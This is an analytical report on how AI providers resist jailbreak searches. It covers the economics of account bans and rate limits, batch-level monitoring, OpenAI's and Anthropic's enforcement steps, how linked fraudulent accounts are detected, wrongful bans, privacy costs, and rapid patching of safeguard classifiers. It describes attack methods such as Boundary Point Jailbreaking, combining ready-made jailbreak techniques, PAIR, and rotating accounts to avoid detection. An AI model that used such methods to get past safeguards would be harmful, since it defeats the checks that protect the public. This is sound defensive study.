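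Better classifiers make bans more expensive for the attacker because they lengthen the search. Davies and colleagues also attacked a simple classifier, made by giving a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, a page of instructions. Each of those searches took around 25,000 to 30,000 queries, so under the original assumptions bans would add only $625 to $750 per search. Searches against Anthropic's classifiers took at least 22 times as many queries, so they would use up at least 22 times as many accounts. In a preliminary analysis, Anthropic found that randomly assigning each request to one of two similar classifiers may also make the attack harder.

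The formula leaves out the cost of developing the attack. Davies and colleagues spent months on theirs, and AISI reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. A skilled researcher's pay for that time could easily exceed $16,500. But an attacker who already has working software can reuse it, so queries and accounts make up most of the cost of the next search.

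### The case for batch-level monitoring

Davies and colleagues don't expect better classifiers alone to solve the problem. They argue that their attack exploits general properties of machine-learned classifiers, so a provider can't remove the weakness by correcting one mistake. A stateless defense also has little evidence of an attack once the search is over, because the finished jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the classifier.

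The search itself is much easier to notice because it involves hundreds of thousands of queries and many flags. The researchers therefore recommend monitoring batches of queries in addition to using classifiers. Banning accounts for repeated flags is a simple example, but they propose a broader system in which a provider combines several sources of data, looks for patterns both as traffic arrives and afterwards, and accepts that some individual exchanges will get through.

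Counting flags across accounts helps because the total stays the same however many accounts the attacker uses. At 60 queries a minute with half of them flagged, the search would produce 43,200 flags a day. The service from the earlier example, with a million legitimate queries a day, would normally see about 1,000. The provider would almost certainly notice the increase, even without knowing which accounts belonged together.

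On a service with a billion legitimate queries a day and a million false flags, the same search would increase the number of flags by only about 4%, which could go unnoticed on a busy day. To detect the search, a provider of this size would have to find flagged queries that resemble each other, as Blacklight and QPA do for images.

Stopping a search partway through also seems worthwhile, because in the tests on the GPT-4.1-nano classifier, the jailbreak generally worked on more unseen requests as the search continued. If the attacker resumes from another account after a ban, the provider may be able to recognize the search by monitoring across accounts.

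The argument is plausible, but Davies and colleagues didn't test a batch-level monitor. Their experiment is good evidence that the search leaves a strong signal. They didn't measure the detection rate or false positive rate of a system that looks for that signal in real traffic, and their attacker had no reason to avoid flags. AISI says both companies have since developed measures against this particular attack, so the query counts from November 2025 may already be too low.

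### Searches by people

Before this attack, an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had withstood a large test by human red-teamers, people who try to break a system to find its weaknesses. According to a summary by Davies and colleagues, participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 chats, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over seven days, four of them got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

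The participants averaged about 81 chats per hour of work, or one every 44 seconds. A limit of 60 queries a minute would not have slowed them down. If each chat counts as one query, the assumptions used above give 1,500 banned accounts and a cost of $7,500. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the participants' time would be worth $185,000, so bans would add only about 4% to that.

These totals include everyone who failed, and an expert may need far fewer attempts. Davies's team needed about seven hours to break one well-defended model, which would mean about 570 chats at 81 an hour. If half of them were flagged, the team would lose two accounts and part of a third, at a cost of about $15. The team may well have worked at a different pace, but even ten times as many chats would cost only about $150 in accounts.

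### Trying ready-made jailbreaks

Attackers without that expertise can try existing jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what this costs. The researchers, who work with the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, ran their tests in June and July 2026. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

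They tested each candidate on requests from five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates |
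|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost an attacker who stops after finding one. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and gives it a longer test, of 103 requests in total, only if at least half of the eight succeed. The estimate is roughly

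cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

If one candidate in ten passes the short test, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average. If one candidate in 40 is universal, that comes to 700 attempts, or $70 at ten cents each. The correction raises the cost when most of the successful candidates are variations on one idea, because the attacker is then looking for a single weakness.

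By this method, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Neither model had a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), incorrectly says that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

None of these estimates includes bans. Timm and colleagues calculate the price per attempt from the amount of text processed and the provider's API prices, without including the cost of accounts. They also don't mention whether any provider acted against the accounts they used. A podcast page about the project, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, likewise describes the costs as API credits.

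Each of the 1,000 random candidates started with 40 requests, and those that did well went on to further rounds. The search therefore took an estimated minimum of about 700 queries per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and 2,300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If half the queries were flagged, accounts were banned after 100 flags, and each account cost $5, bans would add about $18 to the $58 cost on Grok 4.5 and about $58 to the $278 cost on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

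Half may be too high a share for these two models. Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's interface blocked them before the model wrote anything. Grok's interface blocked none of the requests about explosives or cyberattacks. Gemini's blocked nearly all the biological requests but at most 3% in any other domain. A provider can flag a query without blocking it, but one that does neither has no flags to base a ban on. A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 cost only $24 on average, and bans might add nothing to that.

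Claude Fable 5's interface blocked all of these requests. If it also flagged every jailbreak attempt, an attacker who tried all 1,000 random candidates on 40 requests each would lose 400 accounts, worth $2,000, and still have no universal jailbreak. Bans therefore seem to add the most to the cost of attacking models that are already well defended, and an attacker can avoid them by choosing a weaker model.

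Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,200 for each of the 12 combinations of model and domain in which they found none. They used a statistical rule of thumb that if none of 1,000 candidates works, the true success rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. Because the estimate is the same for all 12 combinations, it can't be used to compare them.

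The estimate also applies only to ready-made jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to the target's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They considered these methods powerful but too expensive to run across so many tests. Davies and colleagues had paid $330 and $210 in query fees to break the classifiers of two older models, so an attacker who adapts might pay less than $14,200.

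### When the limits matter

If half of an attacker's queries are flagged, an account is banned after 100 flags, and a new account costs $5, bans add an average of 2.5 cents to the cost of each query. Whether that deters the attacker depends largely on how much a query already costs.

| Search | Queries | Cost per query without bans | Increase in cost from bans | Time at 60 queries a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
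| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Anthropic | 660,000 | 0.05 cents | 50-fold | 7.6 days |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, OpenAI | 800,000 | 0.03 cents | 95-fold | 9.3 days |
| Ready-made jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 | about 700 | 8 cents | 30% | 12 minutes |
| Ready-made jailbreaks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2,300 | 12 cents | 21% | 38 minutes |
| Human red-teaming, Anthropic | 300,000 chats | 62 cents, for labor | 4% | no delay |

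Bans and rate limits seriously hinder an automated search that relies on huge numbers of queries, each using few resources. They make little difference when each attempt takes a lot of resources, because the attacker already has a reason to keep the search short.

A very short search may avoid rate limits and bans altogether. PAIR's successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average, too few to get the account banned even if every query had been flagged. A limit of ten flags would cost this attacker two accounts, or $10. Stricter rate limits wouldn't help much. At one query a minute, PAIR would still finish in under half an hour, while many honest users would find the service unusable.

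Whether these costs deter an attacker also depends on the attacker's budget. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have less time and fewer queries available. Such an attacker could find $16,500 and 3,300 accounts prohibitive, while a well-funded group could afford both.

Attackers can also share the cost. A universal jailbreak works for anyone who has a copy, at least until the provider patches it. If 100 people split the $16,830, each pays about $168, and none of them has to repeat the search.

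## How providers warn, restrict and ban accounts

The cost estimates above assume that a provider bans an account after 100 flags. OpenAI describes in some detail the steps that lead to a ban, but it doesn't say how many flags it takes.

### OpenAI's sequence

OpenAI introduced its current system for business customers with GPT-5. A classifier sorts requests by risk. If an organization (the account through which a company uses the API) repeatedly sends requests rated high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back a reply to a single user of a customer's app while it runs further checks, or block that user.

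These rules currently concern biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar system for its specialist hacking models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

| Measure | Trigger | Who loses access | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed reply | Possible violation | Nobody, unless the check fails | Until the check ends |
| Error and warning email | Repeated high-risk requests | Nobody yet | Usually seven days to fix the problem |
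| Loss of GPT-5 | High-risk requests continue past the deadline | The whole organization | No end date given |
| Block on one end user | Violation established with high confidence | That user | Indefinite, since OpenAI can't currently undo it |
| Cybersecurity restriction | Suspicious activity above a threshold | One user or the whole organization | Apparently seven days, unless an appeal succeeds sooner |

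For biology and chemistry, a customer has seven days to stop the requests before losing access, while for cybersecurity the restriction itself seems to last seven days.

A week's notice gives an honest developer time to find the user responsible, but at 60 queries a minute, the Boundary Point search against Anthropic's classifiers would be nearly finished by then. The search would stop sooner if OpenAI rejected everything the organization sent. If it rejected only the high-risk requests, the attacker could carry on, learning as much from an error as from an ordinary block. OpenAI also reserves the right to limit or block an account for suspicious activity, so it may well act before the week is over in an obvious case.

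OpenAI can warn people who use ChatGPT directly, and can temporarily suspend or permanently close their accounts. It lists attempts to bypass its safeguards among the reasons for a warning, so it can warn someone for a jailbreak search even if every attempt fails. The rule also covers researchers who test the safeguards to report their weaknesses.

OpenAI doesn't say how many high-risk requests count as "repeatedly", or what share of attackers it catches. It has a good reason to keep the thresholds secret, because an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. That reason applies much less to the detection rate, because OpenAI could publish the share of test attacks it caught without revealing what triggered detection.

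### One account, many users

An app's users all share its developer's account, so one person's misuse can threaten everyone's access. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the maker of an app with thousands of users reported receiving a single warning for the whole account. The developer planned to find and ban the offenders but expected this to take more than 14 days, and feared losing the custom models built on that account.

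A jailbreak search is harder to detect when many users share an account. In a hypothetical app, 5,000 users each send 20 legitimate queries a day through one account, and the provider's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the queries, or 100 out of 100,000. Another user then runs a jailbreak search of 200 queries, and the classifier flags half of them. The account now has 200 flags in 100,200 queries, or about 0.2%. If the provider judges accounts by the share of queries flagged, this one looks only slightly worse than usual, and the provider may miss the search. If it goes by the number of flags instead, it may block the account and cut off the 5,000 legitimate users as well.

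The safety identifier marks each request with the user who sent it, so OpenAI can tell a developer's users apart. For example, if one user accounts for half of all the flags while the others average one flag in 50 days, OpenAI can block only that user. OpenAI says in its cybersecurity rules that, after warnings and a human review, it may restrict only the affected user if the developer supplies identifiers. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access.

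Developers can also receive the decisions as automatic notices. OpenAI's *Safety* specifies that each notice is either a "warning" or a "deactivation" and contains the identifier concerned. Each notice also has a field for the reason, which may be empty.

A blocked person who can sign up with the developer again under a new email address gets a new identifier and an empty history. OpenAI therefore asks developers to prevent blocked users from returning, and recommends requiring a login and, for more security, a credit card or identity document. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID, which presumably changes on the next visit. The system also depends on the developer being honest, because an attacker with their own API account controls the identifiers on their requests. OpenAI therefore still has to monitor the organization as a whole, and it warns that the whole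 organization can lose access after repeated violations.

### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic says less about the order of its steps. Its account of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 lists access controls and "offline monitoring" alongside classifiers and the model's training, without further detail. Offline monitoring presumably means examining stored traffic after replies are sent, which would allow slower and more thorough analysis than a check the user has to wait for. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds that the company relies on both its own detection systems and user reports, and takes action against accounts that break its rules.

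Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. The table draws on its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The last row comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign against account bans, which copied the figures from Anthropic's website.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded | Success rate of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
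| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

The last column covers only bans that users appealed, and only about one banned user in 28 appealed in the second half of 2025, so it may not match the share of all bans that were mistakes. If nobody else had a good case, Anthropic wrongly banned 1,700 accounts, or 0.12% of the total. If the users who didn't appeal had equally good cases, the number would be about 47,000. The lower figure may be closer, because someone who opened a hundred fake accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban. Both estimates depend on Anthropic having decided the appeals correctly, which outsiders can't check without its records.

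Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, and without a breakdown by reason, they can't be used to work out how many jailbreak searches Anthropic stopped or how much jailbreaking rose. Anthropic has also broadened its description of what can lead to a ban, which in 2025 mentioned only its usage policy and now includes the terms of service and the rule against using Claude from unsupported countries.

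Google can restrict a user's Gemini account after repeated violations and, in some cases, their entire Google account, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. Losing years of email and photos would be a much harsher penalty than losing access to Gemini, but it would mostly deter people who use their main account, which a careful attacker is unlikely to do.

### One actor, many accounts

To stop an attacker who has many accounts, a provider has to recognize that the accounts belong to the same attacker. The best public evidence on whether providers can do this is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which companies routinely do with their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using fraudulent accounts.

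| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts in total, which works out to an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so few of these accounts would have stood out by volume alone. Anthropic says that one typical prompt, which asked the model to act as an expert data analyst, might seem harmless by itself. The campaign became visible only when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

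The companies accessed Claude through resellers, although Anthropic doesn't allow resellers to offer it in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

Anthropic describes several kinds of evidence that helped it link the accounts:

- **Payment.** Some of the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods.
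- **Network.** Anthropic compared the internet addresses and other technical traces of the accounts.
- **Behavior.** Accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, as if somebody were dividing one workload among them.
- **Outside information.** Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

None of these is conclusive alone. Everyone in an office may share an internet address, and a family may share a credit card. The usual way to combine such evidence is to start from the odds that two accounts belong to the same actor and multiply by the strength of each signal:

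final odds = initial odds × L₁ × L₂ × …

Each L is a likelihood ratio, or how many times more often a signal occurs between two accounts of the same actor than between two unrelated accounts. Suppose the odds that two accounts picked at random belong to the same actor are 1 to 1,000,000. If they share an address, and that is 1,000 times more common for accounts of the same actor, the odds rise to 1 to 1,000. If their requests also follow a matching pattern, and that is 5,000 times more common, the odds rise to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

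Multiplying the signals together is valid only if they are independent, and often they aren't. When a company gives an AI tool to its staff, their accounts may share an address, a credit card and a page of standard instructions simply because they have the same employer. A provider that multiplied these three signals would be nearly certain that it had found one actor. In a sense it would be right, since the accounts belong to one company, but it would have no evidence of wrongdoing. In a jailbreak search, that evidence comes from the flags. Fifty linked accounts with four flags each have 200 flags in total, although no single account would attract attention alone.

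Anthropic's report is good evidence that a provider can link thousands of accounts, but weaker evidence that it can do so in time. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in total. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these came before the detection, how many accounts it missed or how many it linked by mistake. The figures are also Anthropic's own, and none of the three companies it accused had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

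A jailbreak search produces less traffic to detect than distillation does. Even the 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers come to about 4% of the distillation traffic, and at 700 per account they would fit into fewer than 1,000 accounts. But such a search draws many flags, while most distillation requests look like ordinary work. The report gives more reason to doubt that attackers will run out of accounts. The earlier estimate of 3,300 banned accounts seemed prohibitive for someone opening them by hand, but a reseller that manages 20,000 at once has six times as many.

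In 2025, OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking group that was developing malware with ChatGPT's help. The group used a series of temporary accounts, each for a single change to the code, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops*. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI credits its large-scale detection of cyber abuse with finding the group despite these precautions. OpenAI can report only the groups it finds, so the case doesn't show how often such precautions succeed.

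Providers detect some abuse through outside tips. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a network of scammers in Cambodia that OpenAI investigated after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and made it harder for the group to open new ones. Sharing information also matters because attackers can change providers. In a February 2026 threat report, OpenAI observed that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. Anthropic says it now shares technical details of the distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

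### Wrongful bans

In October 2026, a security researcher known as log4j posted a series about taking apart the software of their own Samsung television to see what data it collected. OpenAI disabled their account about two days later, on October 23. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), a Vietnamese account, reports that OpenAI's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and an appeal button. The researcher estimated the loss at about $500, plus some saved usage allowances.

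According to Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, the researcher log4j had used OpenAI's tools on the television but denied using them to find or exploit vulnerabilities. The researcher said they had only done reverse engineering (working out how finished software operates) on their own machine, and blamed the ban on a primitive classifier. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the reason for the ban, so it isn't certain that the television was involved.

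OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni later supported part of the complaint. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports his view that nobody should lose an account merely for reverse engineering a device. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem. His statement is more persuasive than the researcher's own denial, since an employee has little reason to exaggerate his company's mistakes, but it doesn't establish how many people were affected.

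Other users told similar stories, which nobody has verified. CafeF mentions one whose appeal was rejected by form letter within an hour, and another who got an account back about 20 minutes after appealing repeatedly. A developer complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, that the reply to an appeal didn't identify the prompt that had caused a warning or the rule it broke. The developer was building ordinary business software, with logins, backups and administrator tools, and didn't know what to avoid in future.

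Providers have a reason to explain little. Chen and colleagues recommended delaying bans so that attackers couldn't work out which query had exposed them, and a letter quoting the offending prompt would identify it. But a provider could give more detail than a two-word label without quoting the prompt. Naming the rule and the day, for example, would help an honest developer much more than an attacker who had sent 10,000 queries that day.

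Well-known users seem more likely to have their bans reversed. OpenAI closed the account of Pliny, a famous jailbreaker, on April 1, 2025, and restored it by the end of the day, according to Coinlive's *OpenAI Banned Then Unbanned AI Hacker Pliny* (2025). In April 2026, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent platform OpenClaw, over "suspicious signals", then reversed the decision within hours. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that he had been testing whether his software still worked with Claude. Both men had publicized their bans to large audiences. Two cases are weak evidence, but only roughly 3% of ordinary appeals to Anthropic succeeded in 2025.

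OpenAI's advice may also make honest users look more suspicious. If ChatGPT withholds an answer to a permitted question about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI suggests asking again with a narrower scope and less detail. Someone who follows this advice produces much the same pattern of queries as a jailbreak search.

Wrongful restrictions also harm providers. log4j had already begun buying computers to run AI models at home, and bought three more after the ban. Matt Brown, a security consultant quoted by IBTimes UK, said similar restrictions were pushing him towards his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to find hidden commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. Providers can't monitor what people do on their own machines, and they may also lose reports of weaknesses that these researchers would have sent.

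### The cost to privacy

To detect repeated attempts, a provider has to keep prompts, or at least some record of them, and connect them to a person, whereas a stateless filter can discard each prompt after classifying it. The provider therefore examines the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

Linking accounts goes further, because it uses information about who people are as well as what they write. Anthropic says it used data that came with requests to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company and to match the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. The methods that identify people behind fraudulent accounts could also identify a journalist or political dissident who had opened an anonymous account for good reasons. A provider that holds such data could lose it to a thief or have to give it to a government.

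The safety identifier partly protects users' privacy, since OpenAI receives only a hash of the username or email address. But the hash has to stay the same for each user so that OpenAI can connect their requests, which means OpenAI still builds up a history for each person, without their name. Anyone with a list of email addresses can also try to identify users by hashing each address and looking for a match, unless the developer mixes in a secret value before hashing.

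OpenAI stores less of the history of customers with zero data retention, but the extra checks on their requests may cut off a reply partway through with an error. OpenAI can still restrict these customers if their suspicious activity passes a threshold, so it must keep some record of past flags even when it doesn't keep the prompts. A provider could apply this approach more widely by storing only the time, account and verdict for most queries. That would be enough to count flags, but not to recognize that two differently worded prompts from two accounts have the same purpose.

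### Safe harbors and trusted access

Researchers had asked for protection from bans well before the October case. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, argues that AI companies' terms of service and their enforcement discourage independent safety research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. The paper proposes that companies voluntarily offer a *legal safe harbor*, which is a promise not to sue people for good-faith research, and a *technical safe harbor*, which would protect those people's accounts from suspension.

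A promise not to ban good-faith researchers is hard to keep, because a researcher looking for a jailbreak sends the same queries as an attacker, and the provider can't tell their intent from the text. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies for this protection, and offer everyone else a transparent appeals process.

Providers have mostly chosen *trusted access*, approving particular people in advance. OpenAI has one program for the life sciences and another, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security work. Approval at the basic level, Daybreak Blue, covers only a named person or service using a particular model in a particular workspace or project. The specialist level, Daybreak Red, requires a separate application. Before sending any requests, customers of GPT-6 Cyber must also list the internet addresses they will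 use.

In an internal OpenAI test cited by CafeF, the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Anthropic is stricter with Claude Fable 5. It says it will block such work, including authorized attempts to break into a client's systems, until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

Trusted access also makes bans more accurate among the remaining accounts. Suppose 100 accounts exceed a provider's limit for flags, of which 10 belong to attackers, 60 to researchers and 30 to customers flagged by chance. If the provider banned them all, 10% of the bans would be correct. If it had already approved 50 of the researchers and exempted them, 20% would be correct. Most bans would still be wrong, so the provider would also need human review or a higher limit.

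Approval by the provider is a poor substitute for a safe harbor when the research concerns the provider itself, because the company can turn away a critic or take months to answer. Longpre and colleagues make this objection to the access programs of 2024, which they consider too limited and too dependent on the companies. Reward programs and other reporting channels give researchers somewhere to send findings, but don't by themselves protect the accounts used to make them. Anthropic, for example, runs private reward programs through HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes, and accepts reports of jailbreaks by email. It has also opened a HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

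Any exemption also attracts impostors. Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting security research programs, student accounts and startup accounts, and it has tightened its checks on all three. Those checks will be hardest to pass for honest researchers who have no university or employer to vouch for them.

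## Patching known jailbreaks

Banning an account doesn't fix the jailbreak. Until the provider patches it, the person who found it can use it from another account or share it. The quickest patch is usually a change to the safeguard classifier, which is much smaller than the model it protects.

Suppose a customer of the restaurant chatbot finds that it reveals the secret onion soup recipe when asked for a poem naming every ingredient. The provider could block that exact prompt, but the customer could get around the block by changing a word. A rule against prompts that mention both a poem and soup would catch some rewordings, but not a request for a song. To stop the method, the provider has to train the classifier to recognize requests for secret recipes disguised as creative writing, including disguises nobody has tried yet. The classifier must also allow harmless requests, such as one for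 a birthday poem about onions.

### From one example to a retrained classifier

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a provider can do this with very few examples. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The provider finds a jailbreak that worked. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognize a harmful reply afterwards, for example through human review, even if it couldn't stop the reply in time.
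2. A language model summarizes the strategy behind the jailbreak and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this *jailbreak proliferation* and made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The provider retrains the classifier on the original jailbreaks, the new variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The provider adjusts the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses as many prompts as before.

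The last step keeps a patch from succeeding just by blocking more prompts of every kind. If the old classifier blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts and the retrained one would block 30, the provider raises the threshold until the retrained one also blocks 10. The patch is worthwhile only if most jailbreaks still score above the new threshold. The provider would then deploy the classifier and wait for the next jailbreak.

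The experiment covered six kinds of attack, including PAIR. For each, Peng and colleagues prepared new attacks of the same kind and an altered version withheld from the defense, such as one that hid the request with a different code. They protected GPT-4o and two smaller models with Llama Guard 2. Given one example of each attack, the retrained classifier cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on the altered versions.

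Much of this improvement came from the variants. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the classifier was trained only on copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it was trained on the full set of variants. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less.

Another defense in the experiment blocked any prompt that matched text patterns a language model had written to cover the known jailbreaks and their variants. It also reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it was much less effective than the retrained classifier against the altered versions, which shows the weakness of patching the wording.

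The results probably overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. First, Peng and colleagues prepared the test attacks as fixed sets, so nobody searched for a way past the updated classifier. They warn that attackers who know how the defense works may be able to design attacks around it. Second, the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, which its compilers had filtered for inappropriate content. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier could learn what those conversations look like. The prompts also included few of the borderline questions that a patch is most likely to block by mistake.

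*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tries to automate the first step by treating any prompt unlike the classifier's training data as a possible new jailbreak and learning from it. It recognized 96% of jailbreaks from unfamiliar methods. After a median of two updates, it blocked all of them, twice as fast as Llama Guard with the same kind of training. Without updates, Llama Guard's success at blocking unfamiliar methods fell as low as 12%. Harmless prompts can also be unfamiliar, so a live service would have to check the collected prompts before training on them.

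According to *DARWIN* (2026), the main published classifiers, including Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, get no such updates after release, so a company that downloads one has to make its own patches. Learning from attackers' prompts also carries a risk. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines how an attacker could corrupt the classifier by tampering with a small share of the examples it learns from.

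### How long a public jailbreak lasts

The exact wording of a widely circulated jailbreak prompt probably doesn't work for long. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their 67 techniques instead of copying published prompts, because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording. They didn't test this expectation by comparing copied prompts with adapted ones.

Their results do show that the underlying techniques can keep working for a long time, since new combinations of them still broke Grok 4.5 in July 2026. The 67 techniques combine into more than 100 million distinct jailbreaks, so a provider that blocked one every second would need over three years to block them all.

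Whether a known jailbreak keeps working depends on the provider, however. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the previous models from the same two companies. These companies' defenses evidently stop whole families of techniques. Timm and colleagues suggest that providers use automatically combined jailbreaks, potentially millions of them, as training data, which would extend proliferation to attacks that nobody has yet used.

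Progress can also be limited to one domain. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons among the expert's candidates fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. Davies argues that models have become harder to jailbreak mainly because companies have invested in safeguards, and that the models' greater intelligence has contributed little. The change in Grok fits that explanation, since a generally smarter model should have improved in every domain.

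Even a patch that stops a whole technique leaves an attacker free to search for another. If a patch arrives L days after the attacker finds a jailbreak, and finding the next one takes S days, then

share of time with a working jailbreak = L / (L + S)

If the provider takes 18 days to patch a jailbreak and the attacker takes a week to find a replacement, the attacker has a working jailbreak 72% of the time. Patching within two days cuts that to 22%. If the provider also detects the search and slows it to four weeks, the figure falls to about 7%. The formula applies to an attacker who starts looking only after the old jailbreak fails. One who starts earlier would have a working jailbreak more of the time.

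Whether even two days is fast enough depends on what the attacker wants. Peng and colleagues point out that patching helps most when harm requires a long series of exchanges, because the provider can interrupt them. It helps little if one answer can do serious damage.

### Finding out about jailbreaks

Providers can look for jailbreaks in their own records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so it can study and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* admits that this policy does real harm to its relations with customers. Under this policy, a patch may also depend on the same stored prompts as stateful detection.

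A successful jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, so providers also rely on outsiders to find jailbreaks their own systems miss. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Government testers can also report a weakness privately, as AISI did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

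Independent researchers have a harder time reporting jailbreaks. Many of the routes available to them in August 2026 involve a *bug bounty*, a program that pays people for reporting weaknesses, or a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to talk about what they found (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

| Company and subject | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
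|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open program for Fable 5 | No payment and no NDA; publication once Anthropic agrees the timing |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty | Admission by the company and an NDA |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty | Admission by the company and an NDA |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | No promise of a reply |
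| Meta | Outside the scope of any disclosure program | None |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the SpaceXAI address to report a universal jailbreak, including evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. One case doesn't establish what happens to every report, but this finding was about as serious as any a researcher could send.

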